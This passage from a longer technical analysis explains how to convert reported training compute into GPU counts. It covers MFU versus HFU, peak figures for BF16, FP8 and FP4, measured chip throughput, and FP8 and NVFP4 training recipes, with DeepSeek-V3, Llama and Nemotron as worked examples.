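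*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper et al., 2022) describes a method that recomputes only the part of the attention calculation that takes a lot of memory but few operations. In a model the size of GPT-3, this added 2.7% to the operations. On 512 A100s, a trillion-parameter model reached an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%. Each training step took 71 seconds, compared with 94 seconds under full recomputation. Those times imply that full recomputation would have given an MFU of about 43% and an HFU of about 57%. The chips ran at about the same rate either way, but with full recomputation a quarter of their operations were repeats.

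An analyst should pair MFU with 6ND, and HFU with the larger count of FLOPs that the hardware executes, including recomputation. Dividing 6ND by a throughput based on HFU makes the chip count up to 25% too low.

Developers sometimes confuse MFU with HFU. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) describe a video model that NVIDIA trained on 256 GB200 GPUs with a reported MFU of 26%. They treated the omission of recomputation from the FLOP count as an error and revised the figure to 33%. By the PaLM definition, the original figure was the correct MFU, and the revised one is the HFU.

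### The same run against different peaks

The numerator of the MFU formula is the achieved throughput, so

achieved throughput = MFU × peak

Changing the stated peak doesn't change the throughput, so doubling the peak halves the MFU. An H100 that delivers 396 TFLOP/s has an MFU of 40% against its dense BF16 peak, 20% against its dense FP8 or sparse BF16 peak, and 10% against its sparse FP8 peak.

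If a developer measured MFU against one peak, P1, and an analyst multiplies it by another, P2, the analyst's throughput estimate is P2/P1 times the true value, and the chip count is P1/P2 times the true value. The table shows the factor by which the analyst underestimates the chip count when the MFU was measured against the dense BF16 peak and the analyst multiplies it by some other peak.

| Peak used by mistake | H100 SXM | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
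|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse BF16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not listed |
| Dense FP8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Sparse FP8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Not listed |
| Dense FP4 | No FP4 hardware | 4 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Sparse FP4 | No FP4 hardware | 8 | 8 | 12.5 |

The 90-day BF16 run that needs 16,250 H100s at 40% utilisation would appear to need only about 4,060 if the calculation used the sparse FP8 peak. The same run would need about 4,000 Rubin GPUs, but using the sparse FP4 peak would make that look like 320. The opposite mistake, multiplying an MFU measured against the FP8 peak by the BF16 peak, makes the count too high by the ratio of the two peaks.

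It is easy to apply an MFU to the wrong peak because conventions differ. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines MFU against the peak for the format in use, while the benchmark suite *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always uses the BF16 peak. An FP8 run on H100s would have twice the MFU under the second definition. Among hardware databases, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares systems mainly by dense 16-bit peak, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses dense 8-bit peaks. An analyst who applies a 40% MFU from BF16 runs to a total peak capacity given in 8-bit operations will overestimate throughput by a factor of two or more.

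A run that mixes formats has no single peak in the data sheet. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective one by adding up the time each format would take at its own peak:

effective peak = total FLOP / (FLOP in format 1 / peak 1 + FLOP in format 2 / peak 2 + …)

Suppose a GB200 runs 80% of its operations in FP4 at 10 PFLOP/s and 20% in BF16 at 2.5 PFLOP/s. The two parts take equal time, so the effective peak is 6.25 PFLOP/s, well below the FP4 figure.

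Pedersen and colleagues also observed the identity in a month of training on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The run normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, but its developers sometimes switched to BF16 alone for debugging. Throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant, but the reported MFU rose because the BF16 peak is lower.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

On recent NVIDIA chips, much of the shortfall comes from the power limit, which lowers the clock speed under heavy load. The H100's dense BF16 peak is 132 processing blocks × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1,830 MHz, the maximum clock speed of its tensor cores. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large BF16 multiplication continuously, the clock averaged only 1,352 MHz. At that speed the chip could deliver at most 731 TFLOP/s, or 74% of its peak, even if the tensor cores were always in use.

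*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) shows that when a chip runs at its power limit, the time a calculation takes is roughly the energy it uses divided by that limit. In large multiplications the tensor cores are already busy for about 95% of clock cycles, so there is little idle time left to remove. Moving data still slows the calculation, even when it happens in the background, because it uses energy that could have supported a faster clock. In PyTorch's default software for one FP8 multiplication on a B200, data movement used 17.9% of the energy. The paper's version cut this to 12.6% and ran 5% faster than the best version in NVIDIA's library, despite needing slightly more clock cycles.

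Short benchmarks can miss this effect. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 runs 13–21% faster in its first few hundred milliseconds of work than afterwards, because it may briefly exceed its power limit.

Matrix shapes cause a smaller loss. The software divides the result matrix into fixed-size tiles and pads any that are partly full. With tiles 256 rows high, a matrix with 4,100 rows needs 17 rows of tiles, enough for 4,352 rows, so the chip does 6% more work than necessary. Pedersen and colleagues measured average padding of 2–3% for large matrices whose dimensions suited the hardware and about 5% for other large ones. Padding could exceed 50% for matrices under 512 rows.

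Training also includes work that tensor cores don't do, such as softmax, normalisation and activation functions. In a typical transformer layer, matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations and this work makes up the other 0.2%. On an H100, it runs on units a sixteenth as fast as the tensor cores, so even at those units' full speed it would take about 3% as long as the multiplications. It usually takes longer, because it involves little arithmetic on each number fetched from memory.

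Chips also lose time waiting for one another. When Korthikanti and colleagues scaled a 530-billion-parameter model from 280 to 2,240 GPUs, MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. Badly configured communication can reduce utilisation far more. In one robotics run on 256 H100s, a leftover debugging setting made the GPUs exchange checking messages through their CPUs at every step. Removing it raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5.

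### Measured matrix-multiplication rates

Training a model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so the speed of a large multiplication on its own is a practical upper limit on the speed of the whole run. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) uses it as such a limit. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's developer blog, explains that the company now distinguishes three rates: the theoretical peak, the best sustained rate over a range of matrix sizes, and a typical rate over a fixed set of representative sizes.

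| Chip | Format | Measured TFLOP/s | Dense peak, TFLOP/s | Fraction of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | BF16 | At most 731, from the clock speed | 989 | At most 74% |
| NVIDIA GB200 | FP16 | About 1,375, from hardware counters | 2,500 | About 55% |
| AMD MI300X | BF16 | About 620 | 1,307 | 47% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | FP16 | 259 | 295 | 88% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, one of two dies | FP16 | 324 | 379 | 86% |

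The NVIDIA rows come from Pedersen and colleagues, whose tests on a GB200 also show that narrower formats fall further short of their peaks. On matrices with at least 4,096 rows, FP8 was about 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 about 3.4 times as fast, although their peaks are 2 and 4 times that of BF16. Handling the scaling factors causes part of the loss. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on a B300, where FP4 multiplications reached 48–52% of peak with NVIDIA's library and less than a third of peak with another library.

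The MI300X figure comes from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes most of the gap to AMD's immature software. Better software may have raised the rate since that benchmark. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) measures the hardware separately from AMD's library on the related MI300A. A stream of bare FP16 matrix instructions ran at 769–822 TFLOP/s, but a full matrix multiplication through the library reached only 565 TFLOP/s.

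In *Ascend to Science*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured Huawei's Ascend chips, which reach high fractions of their peak throughput, probably because those peaks assume a clock speed the chips can sustain. If so, 40% of peak is not equally hard to reach on Ascend and NVIDIA chips. Despite the Ascend chips' high fractions, an NVIDIA GB200 delivers more than five times the throughput of a 910B.

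The 910B's peak is uncertain. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), Huawei has never published specifications for the chip. That paper uses 376 TFLOP/s and cites an outside estimate of 400. For the 910B3 version, *AscSpMM* (2026) gives 313 and *AscendFHE* (2026) gives 295. Some of the spread may come from different versions of the chip. The measured 259 TFLOP/s is 88% of the lowest figure and 65% of the highest, so an analyst who takes an Ascend utilisation figure from another source needs to know which peak that source used.

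### Utilisation in training runs

PaLM reached an MFU of 46% on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For BF16 training on H100s, the usual reference is Llama 3.1 405B. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported an MFU of 38–43% on up to 16,384 GPUs, which is within the 35–50% range that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy.

Many runs have lower utilisation. MFU averaged 25% against the BF16 peak across 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. Excluding one group of jobs with inflated counts, the highest average for any cluster size was 35%, for 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 14%. These were a research group's experiments, so they are a poor guide to the utilisation a leading developer gets in its largest run.

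A newer chip can have lower MFU than an older one and still deliver higher throughput. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for pretraining on B300s, measured against the dense BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. That is about 470 TFLOP/s per GPU, somewhat more than the roughly 400 that Meta got from each H100. An analyst who assumed 40% MFU for the B300 because Llama 3.1 reached it on the H100 would calculate about half as many chips as Beam's throughput implies.

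Some reported MFUs are wrong. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs seemed to be among the most efficient at NVIDIA, with an MFU of 54%. The model shrank each token's representation from 2,048 values to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the training software counted operations as if the experts worked at full width. The corrected MFU was 18%. Such errors are most likely in models with unusual architectures. For these models, an analyst should recalculate MFU from the training speed if the developer publishes it.

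### Attention and downtime

Even correct MFU figures can differ in how they count attention. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so nearly half of all token pairs are unused. The PaLM formula counts every pair, but efficient attention software skips most of the unused ones. The formula therefore includes work the chip didn't do, much as a sparse peak does. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas count half as much computation for attention, and the Beam report omits it.

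Counting attention raises MFU only slightly when passages are short. In a model 16,000 values wide, with passages of 8,000 tokens, an MFU of 20% without attention becomes 21% if half of the token pairs count and 22% if all of them do. With passages of 131,000 tokens, it becomes 34% or 47%. To get the right chip count, the analyst has to treat attention the same way in the compute estimate as the developer did in the MFU.

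Downtime matters for almost any long run, because developers usually measure MFU while training is running normally, but chips also sit idle after failures and run slowly after restarts. Beam's average MFU fell from 21% to 18% once its developers included the slow steps after restarts, and the lower figure still covers only the steps that ran. For TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* counts only the time in which the chips are performing the model's operations, so it also leaves out waiting time within a step.

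The utilisation figure used to calculate a chip count should cover the whole run, including idle time, because the developer has to own or rent the chips throughout. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. If all of that time was spent on the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP estimated by 6ND, each GPU averaged 342 TFLOP/s, or 35% of its dense BF16 peak. Using the 43% at the top of Meta's reported range instead would make the chip count about a fifth too low.

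## Training in FP8

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, so the BF16 peak is the natural baseline for its throughput. FP8 runs are harder to convert because they mix formats and because training speed rises much less than the peak does. The H100's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, but in most published measurements FP8 makes training 13% to 53% faster.

### Inside an FP8 linear layer

A linear layer multiplies a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights. In FP8 training, both matrices usually start out in a wider format, and the multiplication goes like this:

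1. Software finds the largest absolute value in each matrix and calculates a scaling factor that would bring it to 448, the largest value in E4M3.
2. It multiplies every value by that factor and rounds the result to FP8. This is called casting.
3. The tensor cores multiply the FP8 values in pairs.
4. They add up the products in a wider format.
5. The software divides the sums by both scaling factors and stores them in BF16 or FP32.

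For one number in the result, with scaling factors s_x and s_w:

y = Σ FP8(s_x × x_k) × FP8(s_w × w_k) / (s_x × s_w)

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the best-documented large FP8 run. DeepSeek used FP8 for all three multiplications in each linear layer, including those in the backward pass.

DeepSeek also found a weakness in step 4. On Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, the tensor cores nominally add FP8 products in FP32 but keep only about 14 bits of each sum. In a test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves each partial sum to the chip's ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products and adds the partial sums there.

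### Per-tensor and block scaling

The simplest recipe, per-tensor scaling, uses one scaling factor for a whole matrix. With "current" scaling, the software finds the largest value in the matrix immediately before casting. With "delayed" scaling, it uses the largest values from earlier training steps, which saves a pass through the data but goes wrong if the values suddenly grow. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, advises against delayed scaling.

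A single scaling factor works badly when a few values are far larger than the rest. Suppose the largest activation in a matrix is 1,000 and most are around 0.01. The scaling factor is 448 / 1,000 = 0.448, which turns 0.01 into 0.00448. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is about 0.00195, and the next few numbers are multiples of it, so 0.00448 rounds to 0.0039. Dividing by the scaling factor gives 0.0087, an error of 13%. An activation of 0.002 rounds to zero.

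With block scaling, an outlier reduces the accuracy only of values in its own block. If the largest value in another block is 0.05, that block's factor is 8,960. The 0.01 becomes 89.6, which rounds to 88 and converts back to 0.0098, an error of 2%. The 0.002 is stored with an error of less than 1%.

DeepSeek uses a separate scaling factor for each 1×128 tile of activations (128 values from one token) and each 128×128 block of weights. Because this scaling keeps values within a narrow range, DeepSeek could use E4M3 throughout, including for gradients, where earlier recipes used E5M2, which has a wider range.

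The tiles make the backward pass more complicated. One of its multiplications sums over tokens, so the tiles have to run the other way, as 128×1. The software has to convert the stored activations back to a wider format, transpose them and cast them to FP8 again. DeepSeek tried to avoid this by scaling the activation gradients in 128×128 blocks, like the weights. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning its loss rose instead of falling. DeepSeek attributes this to gradients varying greatly in size from token to token, so that one token with large gradients spoils the scaling for the others in its block.

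Hopper's tensor cores can't apply a separate scaling factor to each block, so DeepSeek's software applies the factors in the FP32 units when it moves the partial sums there. Blackwell's tensor cores can apply them in MXFP8, a format in which each block of 32 consecutive values shares an 8-bit scaling factor that is always a power of two. MXFP8 still needs two versions of each matrix, one with blocks along the rows and one with blocks along the columns.

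### What stays in a wider format

DeepSeek kept several parts of the calculation in BF16 or FP32:

- the embeddings and the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into predictions
- the attention calculation itself, though not the linear layers around it
- normalisation
- the mixture-of-experts routers
- the master copy of the weights, which the optimiser updates in FP32, and the gradients it uses
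- the optimiser's running averages, in BF16

Most of these involve little arithmetic, but attention is the main exception. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so 6N gives 222 GFLOP (billion operations) per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the full figure at about 250 GFLOP for passages of 4,096 tokens. The difference, about 11% of the total, is almost all attention. The output layer, with about 0.9 billion parameters, accounts for another 2%.

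That leaves roughly 87% of the operations in FP8. The formula that Pedersen and colleagues use for runs in several formats would then give an effective peak of about 1,750 TFLOP/s on an H100, compared with 1,979 for pure FP8. Mixing formats therefore explains only a small part of the gap between FP8's peak and its actual speed.

### DeepSeek-V3's hours and throughput

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training compute is 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same BF16 peak. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer passages and 5,000 for post-training.

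The 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pretraining, so the matching figure is 2.664 million hours:

3.29 × 10^24 / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) = 343 TFLOP/s per chip

| Peak | TFLOP/s | Utilisation at 343 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 989 | 35% |
| Dense FP8 | 1,979 | 17% |
| Sparse FP8 | 3,958 | 9% |

DeepSeek calculates its MFU against the BF16 peak, even though most of the run was in FP8. Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 38.9% when counting only the token pairs that attention uses, and 43.7% when counting all pairs. These correspond to throughputs of 385 and 432 TFLOP/s, both higher than 343 TFLOP/s.

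The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 per second on each chip. At 222 GFLOP per token, that is 342 TFLOP/s per chip. Attention adds 28 GFLOP per token, which raises the rate to 385 TFLOP/s. An analyst who knew the run was in FP8 and multiplied the 38.9% utilization by the FP8 peak would get 770 TFLOP/s. Dividing 6ND by that rate gives about 1.2 million chip-hours, less than half the number DeepSeek reported.

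The reported hours may leave out idle time. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported 2.664 million. The company therefore seems to have calculated the total from a steady training speed instead of adding up the time it occupied the cluster. Any omission is probably small, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The hours also exclude earlier research and test runs, which could be a much larger omission.

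Including the other stages would distort the result. The batch sizes and passage lengths that DeepSeek gives imply that the extension to longer passages used about 126 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the pretraining data, but the extension took 4% as many chip-hours as pretraining. Each token took about five times as much chip time, at least partly because passages of up to 128,000 tokens require extra attention work.

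NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of speed tests for its training software, lists a similar figure for DeepSeek-V3, 338 TFLOP/s on 1,024 H100s. But the page counts 260 GFLOP per token, apparently because it includes an extra layer that learns to predict a second token ahead. Each chip in NVIDIA's test processed 1,297 tokens per second, 16% fewer than DeepSeek's, despite the similar TFLOP/s. When two sources have tested the same model, tokens per second are safer to compare than TFLOP/s.

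### Speedups over BF16

At its 2025 developer conference, NVIDIA estimated that DeepSeek's recipe was about 38% faster than BF16 on Hopper, and its charts suggested that MXFP8 was 50–60% faster on Blackwell. NVIDIA's published measurements for Blackwell show smaller speedups. It compared FP8 with BF16 on dense models of various sizes, and its later tests include a smaller model on the GB200 and DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300.

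| Model | Chip | FP8 recipe | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | H100 | Per-tensor | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | H100 | Per-tensor | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | Per-tensor | 1.53 |
| Dense models up to at least 340B | B200 | MXFP8 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | GB200 | Per-tensor | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | GB200 | MXFP8 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | MXFP8 | 1.13 |

On the GB200, DeepSeek-V3 ran 1.28 times as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16, but NVIDIA divided the model among the chips differently in the two tests, so the format may not explain the whole speedup. In all its tests of mixture-of-experts models, NVIDIA also forced the router to send each expert the same number of tokens, which real models don't do.

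Other developers report gains in the same range. *MOSS* (2025), which presents a block-scaling recipe, reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model was 34% faster in FP8 than in BF16. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026) reports a gain of only 13% for a robotics model on eight GPUs, from converting all 218 eligible linear layers to FP8.

The speedup falls short of two mainly because FP8 speeds up only part of each training step. Suppose the linear layers' multiplications take 70% of a BF16 step. If FP8 halves that time, the new step takes 30% + 35% = 65% as long, a speedup of 1.54. If scaling and casting then add 5% of the original time, the speedup falls to 1.43.

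Scaling and casting take time mainly because they move data. In DeepSeek's software, the chip reads BF16 activations from memory, writes them back in FP8 and reads them again for the multiplication. Finer scaling adds work. For Llama 3.1 405B on the GB300, NVIDIA measured 2,585 TFLOP/s with per-tensor scaling and 2,394 with MXFP8, which is 7% slower. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, switching from NVIDIA's default recipe to DeepSeek's block sizes slowed training by only 2%.

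Waiting and communication also limit the gain. In DeepSeek's run, chips waited for one another for about 2 seconds of each 20-second step, and up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip handled communication. FP8 shrinks only some of the messages between chips. With MXFP8, for instance, NVIDIA's software still sends weights in BF16, because sending both FP8 versions of them would take as many bits.

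The speedup from FP8 also depends on matrix size. Larger matrices involve more arithmetic for each value the chip has to cast, which is probably why the speedup on H100s grows with model size. Mixture-of-experts models split the work into many small multiplications, and FP8 adds a casting operation to each. NVIDIA's engineers report that launching so many small operations can overload the CPU that directs the GPU.

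FP8 also saves memory, which can speed up training indirectly. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the saving for DeepSeek-V3 at about 16 GB of activations per GPU. A developer can use the freed memory for larger batches, or to store activations that the chips would otherwise recompute.

For a chip count, the measured speedup is a better guide than the ratio of peak FLOP rates. The hypothetical 90-day run from earlier needs 16,250 H100s in BF16 at 40% utilisation. If FP8 made it 1.38 times as fast, it would need about 11,800. Applying the same 40% to the FP8 peak gives 8,100, which is too low by almost a third. Getting the correct count from the FP8 peak would require a utilisation of 28%.

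A run's throughput can be high enough to rule out BF16. Llama 3.1 405B reached 2,585 TFLOP/s on the GB300, above the chip's dense BF16 peak of 2,500, so its MFU by DeepSeek's convention would be 103%. On the H100, the same model reached 784 TFLOP/s in FP8, above the maximum of 731 for sustained BF16 multiplication implied by Pedersen and colleagues' clock measurements.

### Other FP8 runs

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported a throughput of 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Behemoth, the family's largest model, which it was training in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. If these were H100s, that is 39% of the dense BF16 peak and 20% of the dense FP8 peak. Meta got about the same throughput from H100s in BF16 with Llama 3.1. But Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model and used twice as many chips, both of which tend to lower throughput, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much FP8 helped.

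Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained its Ling 2.0 models entirely in FP8, with the same block sizes as DeepSeek. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports an MFU of 31.4% for the largest, the trillion-parameter Ling-1T, on 2,016 Hopper GPUs. According to the paper, FP8 raised MFU by about 15% over BF16. Ant must have measured both against the same peak, because an FP8 run measured against the FP8 peak would need to be more than twice as fast as the BF16 run to have a higher MFU. That peak is almost certainly the BF16 one, which puts the throughput at about 310 TFLOP/s per GPU.

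Ant's engineers gained far more from other changes than from FP8. Their first FP8 version had an MFU of 16.9%. Better division of the model among chips, faster communication, merged operations and more efficient recomputation raised it to 31.4%, which made training almost twice as fast on the same hardware and in the same format.

NVIDIA's engineers also name MiniMax-M2, another Chinese mixture-of-experts model, as an example of a production model trained with this type of block scaling. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8* describes how iGenius, an Italian company, used FP8 to continue pretraining a dense 355-billion-parameter model. iGenius kept sensitive layers in BF16 and lowered the learning rate early to keep training stable.

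The type of model affects throughput more than the choice between BF16 and FP8 does. In NVIDIA's FP8 tests on H100s, Llama 3.1 405B ran at 784 TFLOP/s and DeepSeek-V3 at 338. An analyst who knows that a run used FP8 still needs a throughput figure from a similar model.

### Doubts about stability

FP8 saves money only if the model learns about as well as it would in BF16 and training doesn't keep failing. In *To FP8 and Back Again*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) doubted that the methods then available met this condition. When a run diverges, the developer loses all the chip time since the last good checkpoint, and a few such failures could cancel the gain in speed.

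A team from the Korean company NAVER Cloud found that training can diverge even in BF16. They trained a small GPT-2 model repeatedly with different random seeds, stopping each run after 5% of its normal length. In BF16, 18 of 188 runs diverged, compared with none of 70 in TF32, which has three more mantissa bits.

Lee and colleagues then tested MS-AMP, an FP8 package from before DeepSeek-V3, on two models with about 120 million parameters. A Llama model trained on carefully filtered web pages learned as well in FP8 as in BF16. A GPT-2 model trained on a different collection did worse in FP8, and the gap remained even after six times as many steps. They suspect that FP8 works less well on "dirtier" data. But the two models also had different designs, so the data may not be the cause.

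Some problems appear only late in training. *the state of fp8 training* (2025), a review of the research, describes experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained normally in FP8 until about 200 billion tokens and then diverged. Earlier studies had stopped at around 100 billion. The researchers traced the failure to SwiGLU, a common activation function that multiplies two sets of values. During training, the two sets of weights behind those values became more alike, and the products grew into extreme outliers. Training became stable when they left these products in BF16 or rescaled them channel by channel before casting them to FP8. With rescaling, they trained on up to 2 trillion tokens.

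Both studies used older recipes with per-tensor scaling, whereas block scaling deals directly with the outliers. Lee and colleagues see DeepSeek's elaborate method as evidence that they were right to consider the older recipes too unstable, because otherwise DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to write its own multiplication software.

The evidence for block scaling is much better. DeepSeek trained two models in both FP8 and BF16, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which the company considers within normal variation between runs. Ant found a difference of at most 0.25%, and about 0.1% on average, over 900 billion tokens with Ling-1T. In *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025), the loss curves of a 16-billion-parameter model in the two formats are almost indistinguishable over 200 billion tokens.

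The remaining difference may come partly from running the model in FP8 rather than from the trained weights. *CurveFP* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 22.62 for small models trained in FP8 and 22.49 for those trained in BF16, with three random seeds per format. Running the FP8-trained weights in BF16 lowered perplexity to 22.54, closing more than half of the gap.

Ant's software also continuously measures how many values FP8 rounds to zero and how far the rounded matrices differ from the originals. Ant normalises the queries and keys in attention because outliers there grew from layer to layer in its early experiments. In another study covered by *the state of fp8 training*, researchers ran the attention multiplications in FP8 as well, and training diverged with every existing model design they tried. Only their own design, which adds normalisation, stayed stable, in runs of up to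 450 billion tokens.

No developer has published a full-length BF16 run to compare with a large FP8 model, and DeepSeek's longest comparison covered less than a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3's training. FP8 could therefore slightly reduce quality over a full run, but that wouldn't change the chip count, which depends on how much computation the chips did and how fast they did it. Instability changes the count only if the developer restarts from an earlier checkpoint, because the chips then repeat steps that 6ND counts once.

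## Training in FP4

The gap between peak and actual speed is even wider with FP4. The dense FP4 peak is 4 times the BF16 peak on a B200, 6 times on a B300 and 8.75 times on Rubin. In published tests on Blackwell data-centre chips, language models with 3 to 11 billion parameters trained only 1.4 to 2 times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. Training in FP4 is also harder to keep stable, because an FP4 number has only eight possible magnitudes. NVIDIA has still trained a model with 550 billion parameters mostly in FP4, leaving a good part of the arithmetic in wider formats.

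### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Blackwell chips support two FP4 formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both store each value in the E2M1 layout, whose magnitudes run from 0 to 6, but they scale values into that range differently. MXFP4, like MXFP8, uses an 8-bit power-of-two factor for each block of 32 values. NVFP4 uses a factor in E4M3 for each block of 16, whose three mantissa bits let it fit the block more closely. Because E4M3 covers a limited range, NVFP4 adds an FP32 factor for the whole matrix. Counting the block factors, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

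Suppose the largest value in a block is 3.3. Dividing the block by 3.3 / 6 = 0.55 would bring that value to 6, the top of the FP4 range. The nearest factors available in MXFP4 are 0.5, which would push 3.3 out of range, and 1, so software normally rounds up to 1. NVFP4 can use 0.5625 if the factor for the whole matrix is 1.

| Original value | Stored in MXFP4 | Stored in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 3.375 |
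| 1.2 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |

In this block MXFP4 never uses its two largest magnitudes, 4 and 6, and it loses the smallest value altogether.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in MXFP4. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher in MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss.

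### The NVFP4 recipe

Better scaling alone doesn't keep FP4 training stable. When NVIDIA converted every linear layer to NVFP4 and changed nothing else, its models diverged early in training, so its recipe adds four safeguards.

**Two-dimensional weight scaling.** NVIDIA gives each 16×16 square of weights a single scale factor, so each weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. If blocks of 16 followed the direction of the multiplication, as blocks do in MXFP8, the same weight would belong to a different block in each pass and could round to two different values. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. Activations and gradients keep the finer 1×16 blocks.

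**Random Hadamard transforms.** An outlier still spoils the scaling within its own block. If one of 16 values is 16, the scaling factor is about 2.7, and any value below about 0.67 rounds to zero. A Hadamard matrix H mixes the 16 values by adding and subtracting them, so that a 16 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of size 4. The transform doesn't change the result of the multiplication, apart from rounding, because it cancels out:

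(A × H) × (Hᵀ × B) = A × B

Randomly flipping signs makes a regular pattern of outliers less likely to survive the mixing. NVIDIA applies the transform only in the multiplication that produces weight gradients. Using it in the other multiplications would mean transforming the weights too, which would undo the consistency that the square blocks provide.

Ordinary rounding always turns 2.4 into 2, and over many steps such errors can push the weights in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.4 into 2 60% of the time and into 3 40% of the time, so the average is correct. However, the errors are larger on average, so NVIDIA uses this method only for gradients. Applying it to weights or activations made a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverge.

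About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16 or MXFP8. So do the parts that FP8 recipes don't quantize, including the attention calculation.

### A 12-billion-parameter model against FP8

To test the recipe, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model mixes a few attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of comparing every pair of tokens. NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, which left 84% of the linear layers in NVFP4. For comparison, NVIDIA trained the same model in FP8 with DeepSeek's block sizes.

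The NVFP4 model's validation loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended just over 1.5% above it. The two models scored nearly the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8. The NVFP4 model did slightly better in maths and worse in coding, where it averaged 56.7% against the FP8 model's 59.5%. The team also removed the safeguards one at a time, starting from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens. Training got worse when they removed square weight blocks, Hadamard transforms or stochastic rounding.

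This run can't be used to measure the speed of FP4 training, because the chips never multiplied in FP4. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a later paper from the company, the earlier work simulated the format in software by rounding the values to NVFP4, converting them back and multiplying them in BF16. An analyst who saw "trained in NVFP4" and used the FP4 peak would have been wrong about how the chips multiplied, even though the phrase correctly described the rounded values.

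### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

NVIDIA used real FP4 multiplications to train the two larger models in its Nemotron 3 family, both of which are mixture-of-experts models with Mamba layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training Ultra therefore took 6 × 55 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12, or about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as training DeepSeek-V3.

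In Ultra, the last 16 of 108 layers stayed in wider formats. So did several parts of every other layer:

- the attention projections, because the model has few attention layers and NVIDIA wanted to keep them accurate
- the Mamba output projections, in MXFP8, because up to 40% of their values had rounded to zero in NVFP4 in a smaller model
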